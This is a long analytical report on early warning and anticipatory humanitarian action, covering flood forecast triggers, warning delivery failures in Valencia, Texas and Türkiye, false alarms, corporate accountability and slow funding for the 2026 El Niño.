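The same alert can count as a hit in the gauge record and a false alarm in the damage list. This happens when the river rises past its threshold but floods only empty land, or when a village floods and nobody reports it. Kuipers and colleagues say the quality of the damage data limits what they can conclude. *The utility of impact data in flood forecast verification for anticipatory actions* (Mitheu, Tarnavsky and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of such records in Uganda and Kenya.

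In the regions of Mali that flood often, GloFAS and Flood Hub did about equally well, and both were good enough to act on more than four days ahead. A fuller account of the work, also titled *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*, adds an older version of GloFAS to the comparison and suggests that the Red Cross could plan seven days ahead and cover a larger area than it does now.

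The gain comes from adding weather forecasts, which both global models use and the present trigger lacks. The machine-learning and physics models did equally well, so the gain isn't evidence for choosing one over the other. The finding applies to places with frequent floods, where people are probably best prepared already. The case for switching is much weaker for rare floods and for districts that seldom flood. The Red Cross could still use its gauges if it switched. It could start preparing on a seven-day forecast and hand out supplies when the water passes the upstream mark.

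### Mozambique: choosing where to trust a model

In Mozambique, WFP and the national water directorate compared global flood models with years of river-gauge records, which showed them where and when the forecasts were reliable enough to act on (Guimarães Nobre, 2026, *Time to act*). They then set a threshold for each location. Software now takes in each new forecast, calculates the chance of a flood at stations along the rivers, and alerts officials when the chance is high enough. Guimarães Nobre doesn't name the models, but IFRC's timeline of the January 2026 floods cites GloFAS forecasts for the Limpopo River.

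Checking station by station makes sense after the Mali result, because a model's average score is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one river. But nobody can make that check where no gauge record exists, so people on unmeasured rivers are likely to be left without a trigger.

Mozambique's government activated its flood plans seven times between December 2025 and March 2026. WFP's *Anticipatory Action ahead of seven flooding events in Mozambique* (2026) lists two to five days for action each time and about 20,000 people evacuated in total. It doesn't list flood peaks, so these figures can't show how many of the seven alerts were correct or how many floods came without an alert.

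Machine learning may also improve the forecasts behind such triggers. In *Enhancing global flood forecasts in Southern Africa using Deep Learning*, Ficchì, Mir and Castelletti (2025) trained an LSTM to correct GloFAS forecasts, using past forecasts and errors and the features of each basin. The correction greatly reduced GloFAS's large biases in the region and made its forecasts useful further in advance. The researchers judged the result by hit rates, false alarms and the value of the actions in the Mozambique Red Cross's protocol.

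### Zambia: a flood that came late

It can be hard to tell whether a trigger worked. For Zambia's flood protocol, sources disagree even about the threshold. IFRC's notification and Anticipation Hub's *Zambia's Early Action Protocols in practice* both give it as a 20-year flood, while *Zambia Floods Early Action Protocol Activation Case Study* (Salazar Diaz, Gantulga and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a 10-year flood at one or more stations.

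The difference matters for the budget. If a plan covers ten stations and their floods are independent, the chance that at least one of them has a 20-year flood in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With a 10-year threshold it is 65%. Rivers in one country tend to flood together, so the true figures are lower, but a "20-year" trigger that covers many stations will still be met far more often than once in 20 years. When rivers do flood together, many stations trigger at once. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Final Report* (2023) reports that so many stations triggered in Zambia that the Red Cross struggled to choose between them.

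The alert on 22 January 2023 forecast floods in ten districts for 28 January. The Red Cross chose two of them, Kitwe and Kafue, where the most people were forecast to be at risk. Volunteers trained, looked for safe buildings and registered families, then handed out most of the supplies on 29 and 30 January. The floods reached Kitwe on 2 February and Kafue on 5 February, and were smaller than forecast.

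This counts as two false alarms and two misses under the two-day rule that Google used. It was closer to a success by the standard of the Uganda study, because families still had the nets and chlorine when the water came. But if the flood had come on 28 January, as forecast, the supplies would have arrived after it. According to both reports, seven days was too short to carry out everything in the plan. Some actions also did not suit the season, such as advising farmers to harvest early when they had only just planted.

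Two days after the Kafue flood, heavy rain began in the south. The flooding in Southern Province affected more than 25,000 households in five districts, and Zambia's disaster agency called it the worst in 50 years. The Red Cross had taken no early action in Namwala, Monze or Mazabuka, the three districts that suffered most.

### The case for automatic release

A fixed rule saves time because officials have already agreed what to do. During Mali's 2022 activation, the decision reached the Mopti region 45 minutes after the signal left the capital, Bamako, according to Mali Red Cross' *Flood Early Action Protocol trigger report Mali*.

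Setting a trigger in advance also prevents bargaining. Once a flood is likely, every district has a reason to ask for the money, while donors have a reason to wait for more certainty. The 2011 famine in Somalia is evidence against leaving the decision to experts, who had months of warnings and full freedom to act on them but did not prevent it.

Another advantage of a fixed rule, which agencies mention less often, is that they can run it on 20 years of old forecasts and count its hits and false alarms. They can't test a committee this way, because its members would already know which years had floods.

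### The case for human judgement

People may know things that the rule leaves out, for example that a gauge is jammed with debris, a dam has just opened its gates, or the road to the listed villages is closed.

On 21 February 2025, the Mozambique Red Cross had to decide whether to act before a river reached its trigger level. Its protocol set a different river-level threshold for each basin. At six in the morning, the Limpopo at Chokwé was still 52 cm below the threshold, but it had been raining hard for 24 hours and forecasters expected more. IFRC's *Mozambique* (2025) reports that the Red Cross activated the plan anyway, on a "no regret" basis, because the people at risk were so vulnerable. Under a strict rule it would have had to wait, even though the peak was expected in only about three days.

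The decision was reasonable, but it weakens the rule. If 52 cm below the threshold is close enough this time, a governor can argue for 80 cm next time, and the false alarm rate that the agency calculated for the threshold no longer applies. Adding forecast rain to the trigger would be a better remedy. The early start also helped less than it might have. Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society activates its Early Action Protocol for Floods* reports that protesters blocked the roads, and the Limpopo villages received their supplies only on 1 and 2 March.

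Human checks can also fail to catch a bad forecast. In Zambia, the national water authority examined the alert and declared it a "true positive" before the Red Cross acted. The flood then came five days late in one district and eight days late in the other. A second opinion helps much more when it draws on separate information, such as a call to someone upstream, than when it relies on the same forecast.

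The value of a review depends largely on how long it takes. On the river with 20 alerts and 6 hits, automatic $50 payments produce a total net benefit of $200 per family. If reviewers stop 7 of the 14 false alarms and mistakenly stop 1 of the 6 correct alerts, the total doubles to $400. But if the review takes a day, and that delay reduces the loss prevented from $200 to $120 per correct alert, the total falls to 5 × $120 − 12 × $50 = $0.

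Most of these plans mix the two. Nigeria's thresholds were reached on 7 September 2025, and Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that the government's weather and water agencies confirmed the forecast before the money was released. In December 2025 the Mozambique Red Cross activated its protocol on the government's declaration instead of its own threshold, which IFRC had never allowed before. Anticipation Hub's *Partners in Mozambique act in anticipation of floods* presents this as flexibility. Relying on the declaration lets agencies act together, but it also makes the Red Cross's money depend on an official's willingness to declare an emergency. That worked in December because the government had its own threshold and followed it.

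A sensible compromise is to release the money when the trigger fires unless a named person objects within a few hours and records the reason. The aid then goes out even if nobody responds, and the agency can later check whether the objections were right.

### Language models and human approval

Some researchers now use language models for part of the forecaster's judgement. In *Community HydroAgent*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model compares a coming storm with past ones and estimates a likely range for the flood's peak and volume. That range determines which settings a conventional river model uses to calculate the flow. The language model does none of the hydrological arithmetic. An expert must approve the estimate, the choice of settings and the updated forecast before the system continues at each stage, and people review the warning before it goes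 out.

In a test on 14 floods of the South Yamhill River in the United States, the real peak fell within the estimated range, give or take 5%, in 10 cases, and the real volume did in 11. Yang and colleagues also tried five language models. Using one to narrow the choice of settings raised the median Kling–Gupta score modestly, from 0.66 to between 0.72 and 0.75. In a larger test on 129 floods, the accuracy of the estimates ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on which floods the researchers held back.

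Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action and artificial intelligence* describes a 2025 workshop in Germany where aid agencies considered simpler uses, such as having language models summarise a changing emergency or write warnings in minority languages. Participants called for human oversight throughout.

The scores for Community HydroAgent measure its forecasts, not whether its reviewers would catch a bad one. A written explanation gives reviewers something to check, but a convincing one may also make them more likely to approve a wrong forecast. Three approvals would take up little of the warning time on a large river that takes a week to rise, but could use up most of it on a small one. An agency could find out whether the approvals are worth the delay by recording how long each took, what the reviewer changed and how the river level then changed.

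## Warnings: who receives them, who believes them and who can act

A trigger can release cash to a few thousand registered families, but most other people in a disaster's path get only a warning. The warning protects them if someone issues it in time, it reaches them, they understand and believe it, and they can do what it advises.

Suppose a flood threatens 1,000 people. The percentages below are invented, and each applies to the people left after the previous step.

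| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Officials issue the warning in time | 95% | 950 |
| The warning reaches the person | 70% | 665 |
| The person understands and believes it | 80% | 532 |
| The person is able to act on it | 60% | 319 |

Most people get through each step, but the warning protects only 32% of the whole group. For every 1,000 people, better forecasts that raised the first step's success rate from about 95% to 100% would protect 17 more, while raising the share able to act from 60% to 75% would protect 80 more.

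Averages also hide who gets left out. Suppose 90% of the richer half of the town receives the warning and 80% of them can act on it, compared with 50% and 40% in the poorer half. The town-wide averages are still 70% and 60%, but the warning protects 55% of the richer half and 15% of the poorer half.

### Who has a phone

The fastest way to warn a large area is cell broadcast, in which phone masts send one message to every phone in range without needing a list of numbers. Spain's ES-Alert and the American Wireless Emergency Alerts work this way. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), American alerts get through even when the network is too busy for calls and texts, and the companies that carry them serve over 99% of mobile subscribers. The share who see each alert is lower,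 because a phone misses it if it is in airplane mode, is out of range or has alerts switched off.

In poorer countries, many people have no phone to receive an alert, and more of them are women than men. Women in low- and middle-income countries were 8% less likely than men to own a mobile phone in 2024, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) from GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators. The following year, women were 12% less likely to use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). This gap is relative, so if 75% of men are online, 66% of women are. The mobile internet gap is about 25% in South Asia and 26% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026). GSMA lists cost, skills and worries about safety among the main barriers.

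The gender gap in phone ownership matters most for cell broadcast, while the gap in mobile internet use matters most for alerts sent over the internet, such as Google's earthquake warnings. *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) reports that the country's internet gap shrank from 25% to 8% in a year. But the ownership gap there is still 27%, and 28% of the women who use mobile internet do so on someone else's phone. Surveys count these women as online, but if a woman's husband has taken the phone to work, a flood alert reaches only him.

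People also need to understand the message. In April 2025 the US National Weather Service stopped translating its forecasts and warnings for several weeks because its contract with an AI translation company had lapsed. Radio stations and volunteers can repeat a warning in the local language to people without phones, and volunteers can also answer questions. The Rwandan tea farmer described earlier heard about the coming rain from the radio, text messages and a women's cooperative, so the warning would still have arrived if any one of these had failed.

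### Why people who believe a warning stay

Evacuating can be expensive. If a family thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will steal its $500 cow during an evacuation, its expected loss from leaving is $100, plus the cost of transport and food. A guarded pen beside the shelter might persuade this family to leave when a better forecast would not. Bangladesh has built raised earth mounds where people can take their livestock before a cyclone.

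Richer people also take risks for their property. In Valencia, some of the people who died in the 2024 floods were trying to save cars from underground garages, according to Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain/Floods*.

Some people cannot leave without help. In July 2021, 12 residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig, Germany, drowned on the ground floor in a flood that forecasters had predicted days ahead. A warning addressed to individuals is of little use to someone who needs two carers and a van to leave. People with no shelter within reach also cannot act on a warning that says only "evacuate".

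Many people who receive a warning don't take even simple protective action. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 67,056 replies to a survey that came with Google's alert for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. Dropping to the floor, taking cover and holding on made up 21% of the answers about what people did, and passing the alert to others made up another 25%. The paper counts both as an "active response" and reports a rate of 46%, but passing on an alert doesn't protect the sender. People who answered the survey were probably also more interested in the alerts than those who didn't.

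The study's statistics show that getting the alert before the shaking had a small effect on protective action. People who got it before the shaking made up 50.5% of all respondents and apparently gave about 53% of the active responses. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, say the early alert increased protective action substantially.

### Valencia: a good forecast and a late alert

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 229 people in the Spanish province of Valencia, according to Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* (2025). "DANA" is the Spanish term for the type of storm that caused the floods. The state weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, that morning, but the regional government decides when to send a phone alert.

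| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | The weather agency issues a red warning |
| 17:10–17:15 | Regional emergency officials discuss a phone alert |
| 18:35 | They are still considering it |
| About 18:40 | The mayor of Carlet tells residents to go to upper floors |
| 19:00–20:00 | Most of the victims disappear |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends the alert |

The times of the officials' discussions emerged during Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra's criminal investigation and appear in Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* and *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*. Three hours passed between the first discussion and the alert. In Catarroja, a badly flooded town, people were already rescuing their neighbours when the alert came. *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana* (Marco, 2026) reports that the mayor,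 Lorena Silvent, told the judge that the emergency service had never called.

Officials had a good weather forecast but lost track of the water level. Firefighters had gone out but later withdrew, and nobody was watching the Poio ravine when it overflowed. The judge, Ruiz Tobarra, found it hard to blame the river authority for this and thought the regional government should have telephoned the towns, followed the news and analysed the thousands of emergency calls it was receiving.

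The wording of the alert was also a problem. Carlet's mayor had told people to go upstairs 90 minutes before the first official alert, which did not include that advice (Marco, 2026, *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*). In November 2026 Ruiz Tobarra concluded that staying indoors was the wrong instruction for people on ground floors and in garages (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). An alert sent at 17:15 would have given people time to get upstairs, but the same wording might have kept some of them on the ground floor.

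The case has not yet produced a verdict. In October 2026 Ruiz Tobarra saw "clear signs" that Salomé Pradas, the former regional interior minister, and Emilio Argüeso, the former head of the emergency agency, could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). The judge found that they had misunderstood their powers and worded the alert badly. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, spent several hours at lunch with a journalist on the day of the floods and resigned a year later. In March 2026 a higher court found no evidence of a crime by Mazón and refused to put him on trial, according to Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026). A separate inquiry in Spain's lower house was still hearing witnesses in June, according to the record of the Congreso de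 los Diputados (2026).

The regional government acted faster in a later storm. On 28 September 2025, soon after the weather agency issued a red warning, it sent a phone alert at 15:28, before the storm arrived (Ara, *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*, 2025).

### Texas: alerts that did not move people

On 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose more than 8 metres in about two hours. Floods across the region killed at least 135 people, most of them in Kerr County. The dead included 25 campers, two counsellors and the co-director of Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls.

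| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 13:18 | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch |
| 4 July, 01:14 | It issues a flash flood warning for Kerr County, which sets off phone alerts |
| About 02:30 | Counsellors report water in two cabins, and the camp's directors send them back |
| About 03:00 | The river at Hunt reaches about 3 metres, and the co-director starts an evacuation |
| 04:03 | The Weather Service declares a flash flood emergency |
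| 05:10 | The river peaks at 11.4 metres |

The flood watch predicted up to 18 cm of rain in isolated spots, but as much as 30 cm fell in parts of the region, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The state's emergency chief, Nim Kidd, complained that an earlier forecast had predicted only 10 to 20 cm (OPB, 2025). The warning at 01:14 was much better because it named Hunt as a place that would flood and came almost two hours before the river there reached 3 metres and nearly four hours before the peak.

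The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) describes what happened after the warning. The county judge, the elected head of the county who directs its emergency response, was away. The emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with no deputy on duty. The county's plan called for "high readiness" after a flash flood warning, which could include evacuating low-lying areas. State officials held planning calls before the storm, but local officials did not have to join them.

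The camp's co-director, Dick Eastland, was awake and monitoring the weather but at first saw no danger to the cabins. Campers and their counsellors could not get the phone alert, because the camp banned phones in cabins. The camp had loudspeakers, which it used every night to play a bedtime tune, but nobody used them to order an evacuation. Under the camp's written plan, campers were to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. The committees concluded that until about 03:00 everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground.

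In 1932 a flood almost as high had struck the same camp while the girls were eating lunch. The director sent them out of the back door and up a hill. The director did not need a forecast to make that decision, though daylight made it easier.

The federal inspector general also examined staffing at the local Weather Service office. Staff said vacancies had not affected their forecasts or alerts. But according to Scripps News, the office had no full-time warning coordination meteorologist until November 2025. The person in that job works with local officials before a disaster. The vacancy could have mattered in a county where officials had ignored the state's preparations, although the evidence can't show that filling it would have changed anything.

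### Türkiye: an algorithm that underestimated the earthquake

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in phones to detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake. The system then estimates the earthquake's size and warns people further away before the strong shaking arrives. A "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. A "Be Aware" alert, for light shaking, is an ordinary notification.

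At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye. That earthquake and another later the same day killed more than 55,000 people. As BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports, the system put the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times more energy, so even the higher estimate was too low by a factor of

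10^(1.5 × (7.8 − 4.9)) ≈ 22,000.

In Türkiye, Google sent 469 Take Action alerts, though about 10 million people were close enough to need one and some would have had up to 35 seconds to act. Another half a million people got a Be Aware alert, which would not have woken anyone who had silenced their phone for the night. Nearly everyone who needed the stronger alert never received it, so trust in the warning and access to shelter made no difference, whereas people in Valencia and Texas had the information and failed to act on it.

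It is hard to warn people of large earthquakes because the warning has to go out before the earthquake reaches its full size. But a smaller phone-based system, Earthquake Network, did better in the same earthquake. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024), in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, found that it gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking.

Google later changed its algorithm and reran it on the 2023 data, and this time it produced 10 million Take Action alerts. Developers who already know the right answer can easily improve a result like this, so the 2025 earthquake near Istanbul was a better test. Mousavi and colleagues report that 90% of people in the area that felt shaking could have received a timely Be Aware alert if they had an Android phone online. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking, the level meant to set off a Take Action alert.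 Only 117,000 of them were in the area that got one, and it came 7 to 18 seconds too late.

The cause was again an underestimated magnitude, though the error was far smaller (6.04 instead of 6.2). The earthquake struck at lunchtime, when people could notice an ordinary notification. The researchers acknowledge that most of these alerts would not have woken people at night.

The people in most danger tend to get the least warning. Within 50 km of the 2025 earthquake, most survey respondents got the alert during or after the shaking. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that, worldwide, 36% of users who gave feedback on the system's alerts received them before the shaking.

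### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The Texas committees found little support at Camp Mystic for the claim that "warning fatigue" was to blame. Several commentators had made that claim after the Texas flood, including KEYT, which described a population "inundated with weather watches and warnings". Only two flash flood warnings had covered the camp during its summer season between October 2007 and July 2025. There had been 34 from 2002 to 2007, probably because the Weather Service then issued warnings for whole counties and now draws them around individual storms.

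Residents may still have received more phone alerts than necessary. The lowest level of flash flood warning does not trigger phone alerts, so the local office labels all its flash flood warnings as more serious to ensure that they do. This makes a missed warning less likely, but residents can no longer tell from a phone alert which floods are unusually dangerous.

Li and colleagues, who reassessed Google's river model, say that frequent false alarms cause people to ignore warnings. They did not test this. Studies that have tested it, mostly on American tornadoes and hurricanes, disagree.

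In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. A 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed over 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether they took shelter. An earlier study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that two hurricanes that missed South Carolina in 1996 had little effect on residents' later evacuation decisions.

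Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a false alarm. The two hurricanes came ashore in the neighbouring state, so residents could see that the warning had been reasonable. Forecasters score a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area, but a resident whose neighbour lost a roof to the wind may consider it correct. Both tornado surveys found little relation between the false alarm ratio people perceived and the official one.

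The studies also measure different things. Casualty records show what happened in real tornadoes, but places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or more storms at night, which could themselves raise casualties. Researchers can ask about behaviour directly in surveys, though people may misremember what they did or say what they think they should have done. These differences don't fully explain why two similar tornado surveys reached opposite results.

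In the survey about the 2025 earthquake, respondents who got an alert but felt no shaking rated it as helpful about as often as others did. They were more likely than average to say they would trust the next alert less (398 people), but 1,022 said it made no difference. Among all respondents, most of those who said they would trust the next alert less had received theirs after the shaking. These alerts were for a real earthquake, so the survey can't show how people would respond to an alert for one that never happened.

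Even if false alarms reduce the response, issuing fewer alerts may not save more people. In the river example from the beginning, a low threshold gave warning of 6 floods but produced 20 alerts, while a high one gave warning of 4 floods with 8 alerts. If 60% of people act when alerts are rarer, the high threshold protects the average person in 2.4 floods (4 × 0.6). The low threshold matches that if 40% act (6 × 0.4). False alarms would therefore have to reduce the response by more than a third, from 60% to below 40%, before the high threshold protected more people.

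Whether people act on a warning also depends on what they lose by responding. Taking cover for a minute is little trouble, but a poor family that loses three days' wages in a needless evacuation has a good reason to stay next time, even if it still trusts the forecasters. Agencies could reduce that loss by paying evacuees for missed work. They could also explain each false alarm afterwards, which is inexpensive and might preserve trust.

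### Who has the authority to warn

In the United States, local offices of the National Weather Service issue flood warnings, and Texas law lets mayors and county judges order evacuations. In Spain, the national agency forecasts the rain and the regional government sends the phone alert. Dividing the work makes sense because forecasters don't know which shelters are open, and a mayor can't run a weather model. But one absent or hesitant official can then stop a good forecast from becoming a warning.

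Weather services ask for a single official source of warnings, a principle that WMO promotes as the "single authoritative voice". People often look for confirmation before they act, so if an app predicts a severe flood and the radio predicts a minor one, many will wait to see which is right. A family with three hours to leave may use one of them to check. Official services, unlike most companies and volunteer groups, also have a duty to keep warning people through the night and after news coverage ends.

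The argument for a single official source is weaker when that source has issued no warning. Carlet's mayor gave better and earlier advice than the regional government, and the headmaster in Nepal saved 900 pupils by not waiting for the official alert. More people would have died under a rule that discouraged local leaders from speaking. A more workable rule would keep one official source for the severity of the hazard but leave mayors, teachers and camp directors free to move people sooner. Officials could also have a red weather warning trigger a phone alert automatically unless a named person stops it. Valencia's quick alert in September 2025 came close to this.

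Google's role varies by country and hazard. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) report that the company works with official agencies in over 100 countries to deliver their warnings to its users. It also publishes its own river forecasts for around 150 countries, some of which may have no such arrangement with Google. In the United States, Google passes on earthquake alerts from a government system. Elsewhere, its own algorithm determines whether to send an earthquake alert and how strong to make it, without a government official's approval.

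### Who answers for a company's wrong forecast

After the Texas flood, the inspector general reviewed the Weather Service's actions, and the legislature's investigators interviewed more than 150 people. In Valencia, former officials may face a criminal trial. Google's own researchers gave the main public explanation of the failure in Türkiye, in a scientific paper published more than two years after the earthquake.

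In 2023 Google told the BBC that the system "performed well". BBC reporters spent months looking for people who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake and found none. Google eventually published the details of its failure, which many companies would not have done, but it chose when to publish them. Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC that the long wait for the facts was frustrating after so many deaths.

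Google describes its earthquake alert system as a supplement to national warning systems. That description is fair in Japan or Mexico, which have dense networks of seismic sensors, but less so in a country with no public warning system, where Google's alert may be the only one. Harold Tobin, who runs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worries that some governments will decide they don't need their own system because Google has one. If Google's alert then failed, the government could blame Google, and Google could cite its disclaimer to deny responsibility.

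Li and colleagues call for more accountability for public flood forecasts too. Courts may be a poor way to provide it. A company that risked a lawsuit over every missed disaster might withdraw a free service from the countries with the fewest alternatives, or issue so many alerts that nobody could accuse it of missing one. Governments could instead require any company that alerts the public directly to record every alert and give the records to an independent body within weeks of a major disaster. Like the Türkiye case, the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar showed the need for such a rule. The BBC also asked Google how its alerts had performed there, and had received no answer when it published its report.

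## Money: why a correct forecast can still be followed by late aid

An aid agency that trusts a forecast still needs money to act on it. With pre-arranged finance, a donor has already committed the money and the agency knows what will release it. In a forecast-based appeal, the agency uses the forecast to ask donors for money. Agencies describe both as anticipatory action, but an appeal can delay aid by months.

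CERF, the UN emergency fund, had set aside $4 million for a drought plan in Honduras, and a forecast triggered its release in March 2026, according to Roberts's *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (2026), an article in a newsletter on hunger. The plan covered up to 65,000 people. The spring crop then failed almost completely across the Dry Corridor, a drought-prone belt of Central America. On 22 September, with the second planting failing too, the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people. The pre-arranged money was available six months before the appeal, but it covered at most about one-eighth as many people.

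### How the main funds release money

IFRC, the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, pays for its early action protocols from its Disaster Response Emergency Fund, which also finances ordinary relief. DevelopmentAid's *IFRC-DREF allocates 77.4 million Swiss francs globally in 2025* reports that the fund approves requests within 24 hours and pays in less than 72. The fund's annual report (IFRC, 2026) says the fund releases money "within hours". These times cover only the release of money, and the national society still has to buy supplies and hand them out. In the Zambian flood of 2023, most supplies reached families seven or eight days after the alert.

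CERF can set money aside for a plan with a trigger, as it did in Honduras. The UN relief chief, Tom Fletcher, can also release CERF money without one. On 4 September 2026 he released $6 million for southern Madagascar, where forecasts pointed to very low rainfall from November to February. OCHA's announcement, *Madagascar*, cites the forecast but mentions no trigger, so it is unclear whether one was used. If not, the money was available but its release still depended on Fletcher's judgement.

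The World Food Programme (WFP) has anticipatory plans in more than 50 countries, according to its *World Food Programme ramps up preparedness and response plans*. It pays for them from several sources, including its own fund, disaster insurance, credit and individual donors. In July 2026, WFP triggered a drought plan in Eastern Equatoria, South Sudan, with cash for 52,751 people. How fast a plan can deliver depends on its funding, because an agency may have a tested trigger and a list of families but no money to pay them.

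Aid can arrive late even after a correct forecast because donors often budget separately for writing a plan and carrying it out. Aid officials call money for the first "build" funding and money for the second "fuel" funding. In its evaluation for the German Foreign Office, GPPi found that the two were often weakly linked in Germany's programmes and recommended more fuel funding.

### More plans, but little money

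The number of anticipatory plans grew rapidly in 2025, and Bangladesh, the Philippines, Nepal, Guatemala and Pakistan had the most, according to Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025*. But the number of plans is a poor measure of funding, because a plan for 65,000 people counts the same as a plan for a million. In 2024, anticipatory action received a reported 0.7% of humanitarian funding.

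The share is higher in the Red Cross fund, which spent a record 12.7 million Swiss francs on anticipatory action in 2025, or 16% of its total, according to the fund's IFRC plan for 2026. That was about 150% more than in 2021, while the fund as a whole grew by 75%, which implies a share of between 11% and 12% in 2021. The fund's total spending fell from 2024 to 2025, so anticipatory action grew while spending on ordinary relief fell.

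Much of the money for anticipatory action has come from Germany, a lead donor since 2021. The German government promised it at least 5% of the humanitarian budget and reached its target of €100 million by 2023. GPPi reports that budget cuts have since roughly halved what 5% provides, and it recommends raising the share to 10%. This would do little more than restore the old amount, since in round numbers 10% of €1 billion is the same €100 million as 5% of €2 billion. A percentage target protects anticipatory action from losing out to other kinds of aid, but not from cuts to the whole budget.

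GPPi's researchers interviewed 152 experts, surveyed partner organisations and visited programmes in Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. They concluded that small programmes also limit how much money early action can save. If a plan costs $500,000 to write, planning adds 50 cents to every dollar of aid when the plan releases $1 million once, but about 3 cents when it releases $4 million on each of four occasions. Such savings require large payments, room to expand and plans that agencies can reuse, and the German-funded programmes only partly met these conditions.

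### The 2026 El Niño

Forecasters could see the 2026 El Niño coming months before its worst expected effects, which gave donors an unusually long time to act.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A forecast releases CERF's $4 million for Honduras |
| Mid-June | The US weather agency declares that El Niño has arrived |
| 18 June | FAO and WFP appeal for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries |
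| 13 July | Fletcher offers up to $100 million from CERF |
| 4 September | Fletcher releases $6 million for Madagascar |
| 22 September | The UN and its partners appeal for $60 million for Honduras |
| 21 October | Fletcher announces more than $50 million for 11 countries |

FAO and WFP said in June that they could already help 1.2 million people and needed another $167 million to reach the other 7.6 million (FAO, *Bracing for El Niño*). Their appeal was for $202 million, so they seem to have had about $35 million when they launched it.

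Roberts writes that the appeal had received about $40 million, a fifth of the total, by 25 September. A newsletter is weak evidence for a financial total, and it is unclear whether this figure includes the $35 million. If it does, donors had added only about $5 million in 14 weeks, or 3% of the missing money. If it doesn't, they had supplied 24% of it. Either way, at least three-quarters of the missing money had not arrived. Checking which reading is right would require the date and amount of each payment, which donors and agencies report to the UN's Financial Tracking Service.

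CERF paid out more, though its total is also uncertain. In July, Fletcher said that more than $20 million had already gone to anticipatory action in six countries, according to the statement in allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). By October, CERF had provided at least $76 million if that month's announcement was all new money, or a little over $50 million if it included the earlier payments.

Other published sums probably overlap with these because CERF gives its money to UN agencies such as WFP, so adding them up would count some dollars twice. WFP reported spending over $14 million on half a million people in six countries between May and early August. Anticipation Hub's *El Niño 2026-2027* puts the total paid out by all partners by June at over $35 million, for almost 2 million people.

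The payment for Madagascar came about two months before the dry spell was due to begin, which left enough time to deliver food and treat malnourished children. The October money left much less time. Fletcher said the next two weeks would be critical and that Somalia, Ethiopia and Kenya urgently needed supplies in place before heavy rains arrived (allAfrica, 2026). Fletcher was speaking more than four months after the US declaration. On the same day, WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, said the El Niño could be unprecedented in strength. The sea surface in the tropical Pacific might reach 3.8°C above average, compared with about 3°C in the strongest earlier events.

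Even if all the money had arrived in June, it would have been small compared with the need. WFP studied 45 countries where about 225 million people were already acutely hungry, and estimates that this El Niño could make at least 49 million more people acutely hungry by the end of 2027. The June appeal would have covered 8.8 million people at about $23 each. At that price, helping 49 million would cost about $1.1 billion, and probably more, because agencies can't know in advance exactly who will go hungry. Roberts cites an Oxfam count of only about $450 million available worldwide in late October to prepare for and respond to this El Niño.

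### Hunger in Karamoja

Karamoja, a dry region of north-eastern Uganda, had an approved drought plan before the 2026 drought. WFP had designed the plan's first use as a pilot to give cash to 15,000 people.

Rain in March allowed farmers to plant, but rainfall dropped sharply from late April to June, according to ACT Alliance's *Uganda Food Insecurity*. Around the end of June, WFP launched a cash programme in Kotido district for just over 6,000 households across the region, with money from the Irish embassy. At five people per household, that is about 30,000 people, twice the number in the pilot design.

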